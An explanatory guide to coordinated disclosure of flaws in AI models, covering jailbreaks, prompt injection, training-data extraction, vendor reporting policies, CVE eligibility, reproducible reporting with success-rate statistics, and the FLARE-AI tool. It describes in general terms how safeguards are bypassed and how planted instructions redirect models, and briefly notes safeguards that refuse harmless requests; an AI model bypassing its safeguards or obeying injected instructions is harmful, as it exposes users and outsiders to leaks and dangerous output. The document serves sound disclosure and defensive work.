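# Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities in AI models

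## What coordinated disclosure is and how AI models differ from software

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it at an agreed time. Security researchers and software companies developed it for software bugs. AI developers have begun to use it for flaws in models, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards or a technique that makes a model reproduce private text from its training data.

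CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, warns in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* that announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one is available. CERT/CC also holds that users of a vulnerable product deserve to know about the problem and how the vendor handled it. CVD addresses both concerns by delaying public notice until after the fix.

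### Roles and steps in software

The finder discovers the flaw and reports it. The vendor made or maintains the product. For an AI model, the equivalent is the developer, which trains the model and either hosts it or releases its weights. A deployer runs the product and has to install the fix, as a hospital does with the software on its machines. In AI, the deployer is a business or public body that builds a service on someone else's model. Some cases also involve a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between finders and vendors. Finders tend to bring one in when a dispute arises or when the flaw affects many vendors' products.

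The steps below follow CERT/CC's account, which adapts an international standard.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Finder | Describes the flaw to the vendor or to a coordinator |
| Acknowledgement | Vendor | Confirms that the report has arrived |
| Reproduction | Vendor, sometimes the coordinator | Triggers the flaw again from the report, then ranks it against other work |
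| Patch | Vendor and finder | The vendor writes and tests a fix; the finder confirms that it works |
| Advisory | Vendor, finder, coordinator | Write a notice of the flaw and its remedy |
| Publication | All of them | Release the notice, after which deployers install the fix |

An embargo is the agreed period of secrecy between the report of a flaw and its publication. CERT/CC cautions that leaks become more likely as more parties join and as time passes, and that someone else can find the same flaw independently. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to publish sooner.

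Real cases are less orderly than the table. CERT/CC describes participants who keep asking what they should do with what they know and who else needs to know it, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

### How the practice arose

CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Researchers and vendors long disagreed about how to handle newly found vulnerabilities. Advocates of full disclosure wanted the details published immediately so that users could protect themselves and vendors would feel pressure to act. Vendors had reason to prefer secrecy, which spared them embarrassment and let them set the timetable. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls coordinated disclosure the "hard-won compromise" that resulted from this dispute.

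A time limit made the compromise workable because it gave the vendor time to work but didn't let it wait forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave put the customary embargo at a few months, during which the finder could still warn affected parties in private. Some finders publish their limit in advance. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, allows 60 days in its *Responsible disclosure policy* and may add 30 in special circumstances.

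Two international standards describe the vendor's side of the process. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) gives guidelines for receiving vulnerability reports and disclosing remedies, and ISO/IEC 30111 (2nd ed., 2019) covers how to process and repair a reported vulnerability. Governments have since turned parts of the practice into law. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites duties on US civilian agencies and, under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, on software manufacturers.

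Since 1999 the CVE program has kept a shared catalogue of vulnerabilities, giving each one a public number, the CVE identifier, so that everyone can tell when they are discussing the same fault. The program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. This means the component must leak information, become corrupted or stop working.

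### How a hosted model works, and how it fails

A developer hosts a model by running it on its own servers and offering access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text and receive answers. The weights, the numbers set during training, stay on the servers. For each request, the model receives a single sequence of text that may include the deployer's standing instructions, the user's words and any documents the application has fetched. The model then computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The server picks one fragment, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

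Developers place safeguards at several points along this path. Refusal training adjusts the model's weights so that it tends to decline requests the developer considers dangerous. Classifiers, smaller models that check for harmful content, can examine the request, the answer, or the activations, which are the model's internal signals while it computes. The developer also monitors accounts and decides who may use what. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that a harmful request once had to get past one machine-learning system and now has to get past several.

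A jailbreak is an input technique that makes a model give output its safeguards should block. Most jailbreaks work for one request or a few, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, even in unrelated fields. CNAS gives the example of a passage of text from ChatGPT's early days that users could attach to questions about hacking, weapons or prohibited sexual content. Anthropic drew on this distinction in June 2026, after the US government restricted access to its model Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, when it replied in part that the technique was "narrow" and "non-universal".

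In a data-extraction attack, a finder crafts inputs that make a model reproduce passages it has memorised from its training data. The text may be personal, confidential or under copyright. The New York Times offered verbatim copies of its articles as evidence when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023.

Prompt injection depends on the single run of text described above. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a public database entry, defines the underlying weakness as a model's failure to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. An outsider can plant instructions in a document or web page, and the model may follow them when someone else's application reads it. In one case from the entry, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a ticket in a project's tracker) from GitLab, a platform for managing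 code. That flaw has a CVE identifier and a list of affected versions, like an ordinary software vulnerability.

### Where models depart from software

A model's behaviour is probabilistic. The server draws each fragment of output from a range of possibilities, so the same input can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. A conventional exploit is usually expected either to work on a given version of the software or to fail. Models, as Cattell and colleagues put it, "lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states". They give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects a filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands may call for no more than new training data, but a report of an easy procedure for evading the filter is valuable. At the other extreme from the missed email, some outputs are so unacceptable that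 a single instance justifies a report. Findings between these extremes have to be judged case by case.

Engineers also can't trace a model's failure to a faulty line of code. When a web form passes a visitor's text straight to a database, an engineer can find the line responsible and rewrite it. A model's answer depends on all its weights together, and nobody can yet identify the few that caused a particular failure and correct only those. Cattell and colleagues list the available remedies as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Developers can also act outside the model, as they did for the first CVE for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. Outsiders could use the scores from Proofpoint's email filter to build a copy of it, and the mitigation was to reveal less information through the API.

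Fixing a vulnerability in an AI model usually makes attacks succeed less often without removing the underlying cause. CNAS attributes this to how models learn. Training produces an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Better data makes that boundary more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly. Classifiers have the same limitation because they also learn from examples.

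The success rate that remains after a fix matters because attackers can try repeatedly. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if a fix cuts p from 50% to 1%, an attacker with 100 tries still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring and account bans are therefore part of the fix, because they limit the number of tries.

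It is unclear how far defenders can lower the rate. CNAS reports that by January 2026 one of Anthropic's defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, although testers still found narrower ones. In April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The two results involve different systems and attackers, so they are not evidence of a decline. They do show that a good test result holds only for the attack methods of the time. Strong safeguards can also block harmless requests, and Anthropic chose cautious ones for Fable 5 knowing that this would sometimes happen.

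An attack on one AI model may also work on competitors' models. Software products share faults too, but these normally come from a shared component, and vendors can check whether they use it. Competing AI models share a way of learning rather than a component that an outsider could look up. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that weaknesses in AI are for this reason "generally model independent": tampering with inputs may affect any model that takes inputs. However, in research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, combinations of simple, public techniques yielded tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, while the other two held up better. A developer who receives a report still cannot assume that the problem affects only its own model. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recall an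 earlier team that reported one text-encoding attack to several providers of commercial language models, most of which did not fix it at the time.

A software advisory can name the faulty component and the corrected version while leaving an attacker with substantial work to do. A jailbreak may be a single sentence, so an accurate description of it can amount to the attack itself, which anyone can repeat by typing it. Some jailbreaks take a skilled team to construct, but a finished prompt is easy to copy, and CNAS accordingly treats publishing a technique and publishing a working prompt as different degrees of risk.

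A flaw in an AI model may harm people who have no connection with the system. A thief who exploits a bug in a bank's software robs the bank or its customers, so the bank has good reason to install the patch. When someone jailbreaks a model to plan an attack, the model keeps running normally and the victims are people outside the system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives. A deployer whose chatbot gave such an answer might see nothing wrong in its own records. Data extraction also harms outsiders, because it exposes the words of people whose writing was in the training data.

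When a developer changes a model hosted on its own servers, the change reaches every user at once, without a long wait for deployers to install a patch. This is not possible with released weights, which anyone can download and keep. However, Cattell and colleagues observe that users of hosted models cannot tell which version they are using, and that nobody outside the developer can reproduce a problem once the developer has dealt with it.

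### The case for treating model flaws as ordinary vulnerabilities

Some dispute that these differences call for new categories. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, which Lai and Spring wrote for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in August 2023, states that "AI is a type of software system" and that AI engineers must adopt vulnerability identifiers such as CVE. Piao and colleagues describe this position as focused on outcomes. If a command makes a system leak sensitive data, the system has a vulnerability, whether the command exploited a database query or a language model. Bieringer and colleagues disagree and call the attempt to apply existing methods "doomed to fail".

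Lai and Spring concede that inputs crafted to fool a model are "practically different" from the older problem of unchecked input, even if the two are conceptually alike. But they argue that the ordinary software around a model is a higher priority, because an attacker who can break into that software has no need to fool the model.

The chipmaker NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that a model that is jailbroken or repeats its training data is performing inference as designed. NVIDIA places the vulnerability in the application that failed to control access or filter the output, just as a website is at fault if it passes hostile queries to its database. In its view, a CVE identifier for the model would only restate that models in general are open to such attacks. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model whose training data someone has deliberately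 poisoned, because the corrupted weights are then a distinct object that people can track. According to minutes of the CVE Board, its working group on AI also found that most issues arise in applications of models.

NVIDIA's argument is strongest for a bare file of weights, which has no access control or output filter of its own. It is weaker for a hosted model, because the developer runs the weights, the classifiers and the API as one product and is responsible whether the fault is in the model or the application. Whether the fault should get a catalogue number is a separate question from whether the developer should be told about it privately and fix it.

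Prompt injection and data extraction fit the outcome-based view well, because in both cases information reaches someone who should not have it. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. When a model explains how to make a weapon, no component has leaked a secret or stopped working, so the case meets the CVE definition only on a generous reading of "integrity". CERT/CC defines a vulnerability more broadly, as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a developer's rule against helping with weapons could reasonably count as such a policy. Cattell and colleagues avoid the argument by proposing the broader word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Whether anyone will accept a finder's report depends on the definition used, and jailbreaks were among the findings most often ruled out of scope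 in the vendor policies that Piao and colleagues surveyed.

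## Deciding whether a finding is reportable and where to send it

A finder first has to work out what kind of flaw they have found, because developers send different kinds to different teams and refuse some. Suppose an AI assistant reads a user's email. If an outsider can make it forward the user's messages to a stranger, the finding is a security vulnerability. If the user can make the assistant explain how to produce a nerve agent, the finding is a safety flaw. If the assistant invents a court case without anyone attacking it, the result is unwanted content, which developers tend to handle as product feedback.

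The name of a technique isn't enough to decide whether a finding is reportable. Microsoft's reward rules, as Cattell and colleagues described them in 2024, exclude prompt injection unless it reaches privileged information belonging to other users, so the same injected prompt could qualify in one application and not in another. Data extraction is also hard to classify. Cattell and colleagues class an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT as a systematic error, alongside an image classifier's mislabelling of photographs, but someone whose personal details appeared in the output would more likely call it a leak.

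The finder must also work out whose flaw it is, but may not know which model an application runs on. Piao and colleagues recommend that deployers either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or name the AI services they depend on. If the attack also works through the developer's own interface, the finder needs to report it to both the deployer and the developer.

### What vendors' policies accept

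Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI vendors from nine product categories compiled by the research firm Gartner. They searched for each vendor's reporting rules on its website, on platforms that host bug bounties (programs that pay for valid reports) and through search engines, and found 168 policy documents. They then compared the flaws named in the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and with 260 academic articles on AI security.

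Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel and 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that supply models, 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI flaws.

The percentages for particular types of flaw have a much smaller base. Each is a share of the policy statements that explicitly place that type in or out of scope, and there were 140 such statements across all types.

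| Type of flaw | Ruled in scope | Ruled out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Model extraction means copying a model, for instance by collecting its answers to many queries. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors accept reports of it so readily because their own intellectual property is at risk. Their introduction puts the share for hallucination, the confident invention of false information, at 17%, but their counts give 14%. The counts are so small that one more policy could change a percentage considerably. Three vendors accepted reports of jailbreaks, which is 27% of those that mentioned jailbreaks and about 1% of the whole sample.

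When vendors' policies defined a flaw by the security property affected, such as access to data, rather than by the technique used, vendors accepted it in 29 of 32 cases. A finder whose jailbreak also exposes another person's data should therefore describe the exposure first. Among vendors that explained their exclusions, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected and five cited results that testers could not reproduce.

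Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These vendors tell finders how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain their rules in detail. Another 29 simply add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI, direct AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel.
- **Silent (115 vendors).** Their own policies do not mention AI flaws, although 49 of them use a bounty platform whose submission form offers AI categories.
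- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Seven expressly refuse AI reports. The other 96 are the vendors with no channel at all.

The last label needs careful interpretation because most of the vendors under it have published no position on AI flaws, and they won't necessarily refuse reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has patched prompt-injection flaws although its policy doesn't mention them.

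Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents from the AI Incident Database, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The true gap may be smaller, because the database relies heavily on press coverage, which favours visible harms over quietly repaired security faults. Policies also change quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, and developers have revised their rules since.

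### Rules at the main developers

The large developers separate security faults from model behaviour, but they offer very different routes for reporting jailbreaks. In its policy on assigning CVE identifiers, OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses and encourages finders to report them through dedicated safety channels. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

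Anthropic likewise excludes adversarial testing of its models from its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025. But in the same document, it welcomes jailbreak reports at a separate user-safety email address and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. If a flaw affects several companies, Anthropic wants finders to report it to each one.

In 2026 Anthropic added an unpaid program for jailbreaks that obtain help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit to it without signing a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both run paid programs for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that finders outside these programs have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak.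 Anthropic's email address is a partial exception, though it is unclear whether the company's promise to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days covers messages sent there.

Google announced a separate reward program for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that it covers attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive information without the user's approval or steal a model's parameters. Google excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as such, and asks users to report content problems from within the product. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists hallucinations among the exclusions.

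Google's first criteria for AI products excluded reports of harmful answers that were already available online (Google, 2023), and its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contain the same exclusion. A finder would therefore need to show that the model provided something a search would not.

Companies can also disagree about the same attack. The security company FireTail showed that invisible instructions could make Google's Gemini include links to malicious sites in its answers. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* contrasts Google's response with that of Amazon's engineers, who treat protection against such attacks as fundamental.

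Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. One type it accepts, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, is an input that produces "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output from the model". Read literally, this wording would exclude an attack that works only some of the time. Meta excludes jailbreaks and content issues, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and rejects results that testers cannot reproduce consistently.

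xAI, now SpaceXAI, also excludes model issues from its bounty program and directs them to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one finder's account, but it is a reason not to treat a published address as proof that someone will act on a report.

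When a developer releases a model's weights, the model card, which describes the model's purpose and limits, may be the best guide to what counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with Mistral's sparse card for a base model that the company expected others to adapt and build into larger systems. If a developer releases a base model without safeguards and says so, a harmful answer doesn't contradict the developer's claims. A deployer who adds safeguards makes a new claim about the model, so a bypass of those safeguards is the deployer's flaw to fix. Hugging Face, which hosts released weights, leaves more room for unfamiliar findings and tells finders that its categories "are not exhaustive".

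### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) explains the exclusion. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same is difficult. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible". Google later added that a reward program was the wrong format for content issues because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave).

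Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. They also tried Google's in-product reporting. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but receives no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. A second form, for unlawful content, comes with no guarantee of action. Neither has a place for the finder to describe the method that produced the answer, which a developer needs to know to stop that method from working on other requests.

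The argument about sessions is weak for the most dangerous jailbreaks, whose victims may never have used the model. The argument about duplicates is stronger, particularly now that finders use AI to search for flaws and write reports. Google receives 15 times as many duplicates as it did in 2023, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. But duplicates mainly make it harder to decide whom to pay, and a developer can accept reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks. A developer can also fix a severe jailbreak even if it can't remove every one. Google's reasons justify declining to reward every jailbreak, but not leaving finders without a direct way to report a universal one.

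Google accepted in 2024 that jailbreaks do real harm to its systems. It said it would keep reviewing the exclusion and planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks.

### When a model flaw can get a CVE identifier

CVE identifiers are issued by CVE Numbering Authorities, organisations that each cover an agreed scope. MITRE, the non-profit that manages the program, handles disputes. OpenAI is the authority for its own products, so a finder who wants an identifier for a flaw in one of them applies to OpenAI first.

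A model-related flaw has the best chance of receiving a CVE identifier when it breaches confidentiality, integrity or availability in a product that others can identify and track. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has received identifiers for such flaws. One flaw from 2023 let an attacker use the language model to run code on the machine hosting the application. The precedents are less clear when the model itself makes the mistake. The security firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, which relied on machine learning. CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about the flaw, but it received no CVE identifier. Cattell and colleagues contrast this with a flaw in Proofpoint's email filter, which did receive one.

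OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to important, exploitable flaws in software that it distributes, including flaws that users must act to resolve, but not to faults on its own servers. This suits a catalogue that people check to see whether they need to update something, since users of a hosted model have nothing to install. Other companies have occasionally obtained identifiers for flaws in hosted services. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks as a type of fault, with no exception for software that it distributes, so releasing a model's weights would not by itself make a jailbreak eligible.

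### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process, coordinated flaw disclosure, for flaws that the CVE system leaves out. Their notion of a flaw is broad, and what counts as one depends on each model's stated intent and scope rather than on a single definition for every product.

The developer would record a statement of intent and a statement of scope in an extended model card. The statement of intent would set out the system's purpose and, where possible, measurable targets. For a malware detector, these might be a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a false-negative rate of 0.1. The statement of scope would list known problems that the developer cannot or does not intend to fix within the next year.

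Suppose a card promises that an image generator produces pictures safe for children, and a user finds requests that make it produce violent ones. The process would run as follows:

1. The user submits the requests, the resulting images and an explanation of how they violate the card.
2. The developer checks that the samples support the claim.
3. The developer decides whether the behaviour violates the card. It can ask for more data if the samples are incomplete or statistically biased.
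4. If the developer rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can examine confidential evidence from the developer without showing it to the user.

Software would store the samples from accepted reports and rerun them periodically, so that the developer would notice if a later version of the model reintroduced the flaw. A public catalogue, Common Flaws and Exposures, would serve the same purpose for AI models as CVE does for software.

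The obvious weakness is that developers write the cards. A developer that promises little has few reportable flaws, and Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that Mistral's card was too incomplete for their process. Their partial answer is a "common use" clause, which would require developers to add a use to the card once it passes a set threshold, such as a share of users or a number of deployments, even if they never intended the model for it. At first, however, developers would identify these uses themselves.

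For jailbreaks, the appeal panel is the more useful part of the proposal. At present a developer can reject a report that only it has the data to verify, and the finder's main recourse is to go public. A panel would give finders another option, but it would depend on developers agreeing to take part. The stored samples would also need strong protection, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be useful to attackers.

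### Where to send each type of finding

The finder should check that a channel is still open before using it. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source program on 1 October 2026, after invalid automated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Google directs finders to its other programs and promises an update in early 2027.

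The channel can also determine what becomes public. From 1 December 2026, new reports that earn at least $10,000 from Google's main reward program will normally appear online automatically, no sooner than 30 days after the fix.

CERT/CC is the usual fallback when a company has no reporting channel or does not respond. Finders can also reach CERT/CC through FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in July 2026.

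| Finding | First channel | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of another user's data, or an unauthorised change to an account | Security channel of the company that runs the product | CERT/CC |
| Prompt injection in an application | Deployer's security channel, with the affected data or action described first | Model's developer, then CERT/CC |
| Theft of a hosted model's parameters | Developer's security channel | CERT/CC |
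| Personal or confidential text from training data | Developer's security channel, as a data leak | CERT/CC |
| Universal jailbreak for weapons | Paid program at OpenAI or Anthropic, if accepted; otherwise the developer's safety contact | CERT/CC, directly or through FLARE-AI |
| Cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program | Anthropic's user-safety address |
| Other jailbreak of a hosted model | Developer's safety contact; at Google, in-product reporting | CERT/CC, directly or through FLARE-AI |
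| Flaw in a model with released weights | Developer that released the weights, after checking the model card | Platform that hosts the weights, then CERT/CC |
| Bug in open-source software around a model | Maintainer's security channel; for Google's software, another Google program | CERT/CC |
| Hallucination, offensive answer or copyrighted text | In-product reporting or the developer's content form | AI Incident Database, if harm has resulted |

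## Writing a report that others can reproduce

Before a developer can fix a flaw, someone on its staff has to reproduce it. That person may get a refusal because they are testing a newer version of the model or using a different interface, but the model may also refuse by chance when nothing has changed. The report has to contain enough detail to tell these cases apart.

Reviewers of software bug reports have become harder to convince. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the cURL software project, says in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% were starting in 2025. He adds that each report now takes longer to check. GitHub has begun to require a working proof of concept, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

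*Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of open-source bug reports, found no significant difference in validity between reports involving AI and others, although many maintainers blame AI-written submissions for invalid reports. Among rejected reports, those involving AI were more likely to contain incorrect claims (by 4.6 percentage points) or findings that maintainers could not reproduce (by 3.7 points). These figures concern software, whereas a finder who reports a jailbreak in an AI model may have to convince a reviewer with an attack that fails more often than it succeeds.

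### What to include

In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors proposed a standard AI flaw report in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises what the template requires: the system concerned, timestamps, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the developer set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, it also recommends statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

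Steps to reproduce a model flaw involve more than a prompt. A finder should record the following:

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model name and version, with the date and time of each attempt | The developer can identify what was running |
| Interface, mode and country | Safeguards can differ between a website, an API and another company's product; local law may also matter |
| System prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) and any documents supplied | The model receives them together with the user's words |
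| Sampling settings, such as temperature | They affect how often the server picks less probable fragments of text |
| Number of attempts and success rate | The reviewer knows how often to expect the flaw |
| How the finder judged success | The reviewer can apply the same test |
| Other models tried, including those that resisted | Other developers may need a warning |
| Suspected impact | The developer can decide how urgently to act |
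| Earlier reports and any public disclosure | Attackers may already know about the flaw |
| Wish for credit or anonymity | The developer knows whom to name |
| Planned publication date | The two sides can agree an embargo |

A model's name is not enough to identify the system a finder tested. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and can be used through a website, an API or products such as Cursor. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but no standard fields for these other details. The finder should therefore put them in the description, and write "unknown" where the interface hides a setting. Including a session identifier also helps the developer find the conversation in its logs.

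The report should state what the model did and what it should have done, but the finder does not have to explain the cause. Longpre and colleagues consulted academic researchers, who pointed out that an outsider often cannot know whether a behaviour came from training data or a hidden system prompt.

The description of impact should name a plausible victim and state what an attacker would gain. Severity scores come later, and the developer may dispute them. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many frontier developers before release, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers still contest the severity of its findings and do not guarantee that they will act.

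### Reporting a success rate

Suppose a finder sends one prompt 50 times, starting a new conversation each time, and the attack succeeds 14 times. The observed success rate is 28%. Another 50 attempts would probably give a slightly different figure, so the report should include a confidence interval. The Wilson interval is a common choice for proportions:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

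Here p is the observed rate, 0.28, n is the number of attempts, 50, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is (0.318 ± 0.130) / 1.077, or about 17% to 42%. If many finders repeated the experiment and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The finder can use the interval to tell the reviewer how many attempts to make. If the true rate is 28%, a reviewer who tries the prompt once has a 72% chance of seeing it fail. The chance of ten failures in a row is about 4%, but it is about 15% if the true rate is at the bottom of the interval. Even at that lower rate, sixteen attempts would give the reviewer a 95% chance of at least one success.

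Ten times as many attempts with the same success rate would narrow the interval to 24–32%. This is rarely worth doing for a dangerous jailbreak, because every success produces more hazardous text and the reviewer mainly needs to know that the attack works often enough to matter.

The interval accounts only for random variation between attempts, not for how the finder chose the prompt or for mistakes in judging success. A finder who tries 20 prompts and reports the best one will tend to overstate its success rate, and should test that prompt again on fresh attempts. If an automated judge recognises every real success but also accepts 10% of the failures, an observed rate of 28% corresponds to a true rate of 20%. The finder should describe the judging rule and check a sample of the answers by hand.

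A report that claims a universal jailbreak needs to break down its results by question. If a tester asks ten harmful questions five times each and the attack succeeds 14 times, it might work occasionally on all ten questions, or almost every time on three and never on the other seven. The formula above would give the same interval in both cases because it treats all 50 attempts as independent tests of one rate.

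### When the model changes before the developer tests it

Now suppose that a week later the developer tries the same prompt 50 times and gets two successes, a rate of 4% with an interval of about 1% to 13%. The two intervals do not overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The developer may have updated the model or its classifiers without announcing it, or its reviewer may be using a different interface, system prompt or definition of success.

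The finder can narrow down the cause by repeating the original test through the original interface. If the attack still succeeds about 28% of the time, the reviewer's setup is probably different. If it now succeeds about 4% of the time, the public system has probably changed, and the finder's dated transcripts and session identifiers become the main evidence that the flaw existed. The developer can check them against its logs and rerun the attack on the earlier version if it has kept one, but outsiders usually can't do either.

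The developer should not close such a report as unreproducible, because the attack still worked twice and an attacker can keep trying. If an update was not designed as a fix, a later one may also restore the old behaviour.

A developer can also update the model partway through the finder's test. If 14 of the first 25 attempts succeed and none of the next 25 do, the overall success rate is 28%, but that probably describes neither version of the model. The finder therefore needs to record the time of each attempt, not just the date of the test. Some APIs let users select a dated version of a model, which helps, but the developer can still change the classifiers around it.

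When a model's weights are released, everyone can test the same file. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial on one such model, OLMo, at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, which tested the coordinated flaw disclosure process that Cattell and colleagues had proposed. Longpre and colleagues recount that participants received model cards and prepared statistically valid reports on a dedicated platform, and that an independent panel settled disputes. The trial is evidence that outsiders can write such reports when someone provides the platform and the panel, which finders working alone on a hosted model normally lack.

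### FLARE-AI

Longpre and his co-authors planned a prototype website for submitting reports when they published their template, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). FLARE-AI, a reporting tool, followed in 2026. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They then designed the tool to address the five problems they had identified.

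| Problem | What they found | Response in FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels; only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports | A directory of 15 reporting systems |
| Scope is unclear and categories are incompatible | Systems accepted different types of issue and classified harms differently | One form for all flaws and incidents |
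| Forms collect uneven information | The number of fields ranged from 7 to 53 | 6 required fields and up to 30 in total |
| Recipients rarely pass reports on | Eight systems had some process for sharing, but there was little evidence of developers sharing with competitors | One report for several recipients |
| Finders get little guidance on illegal material | Only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on child sexual abuse material | A check at the start of the form |

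In the comparison, only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already made the flaw public or planned to soon, although recipients called this critical for deciding what to handle first.

The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the third ends the normal submission. Otherwise, the first two answers determine whether the finder gets the form for a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. For example, a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone but could help an attacker would be a vulnerability, and the finder would then see questions about the attacker's aims and the access required.

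The finished report is a file in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read, or in JSON-LD, which also labels the relationships between items such as a model and its developer. Recipients can convert it to the formats that CERT/CC and other bodies use. The finder can download the file and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators, government agencies and incident databases. The software preselects some recipients based on the model and the type of flaw.

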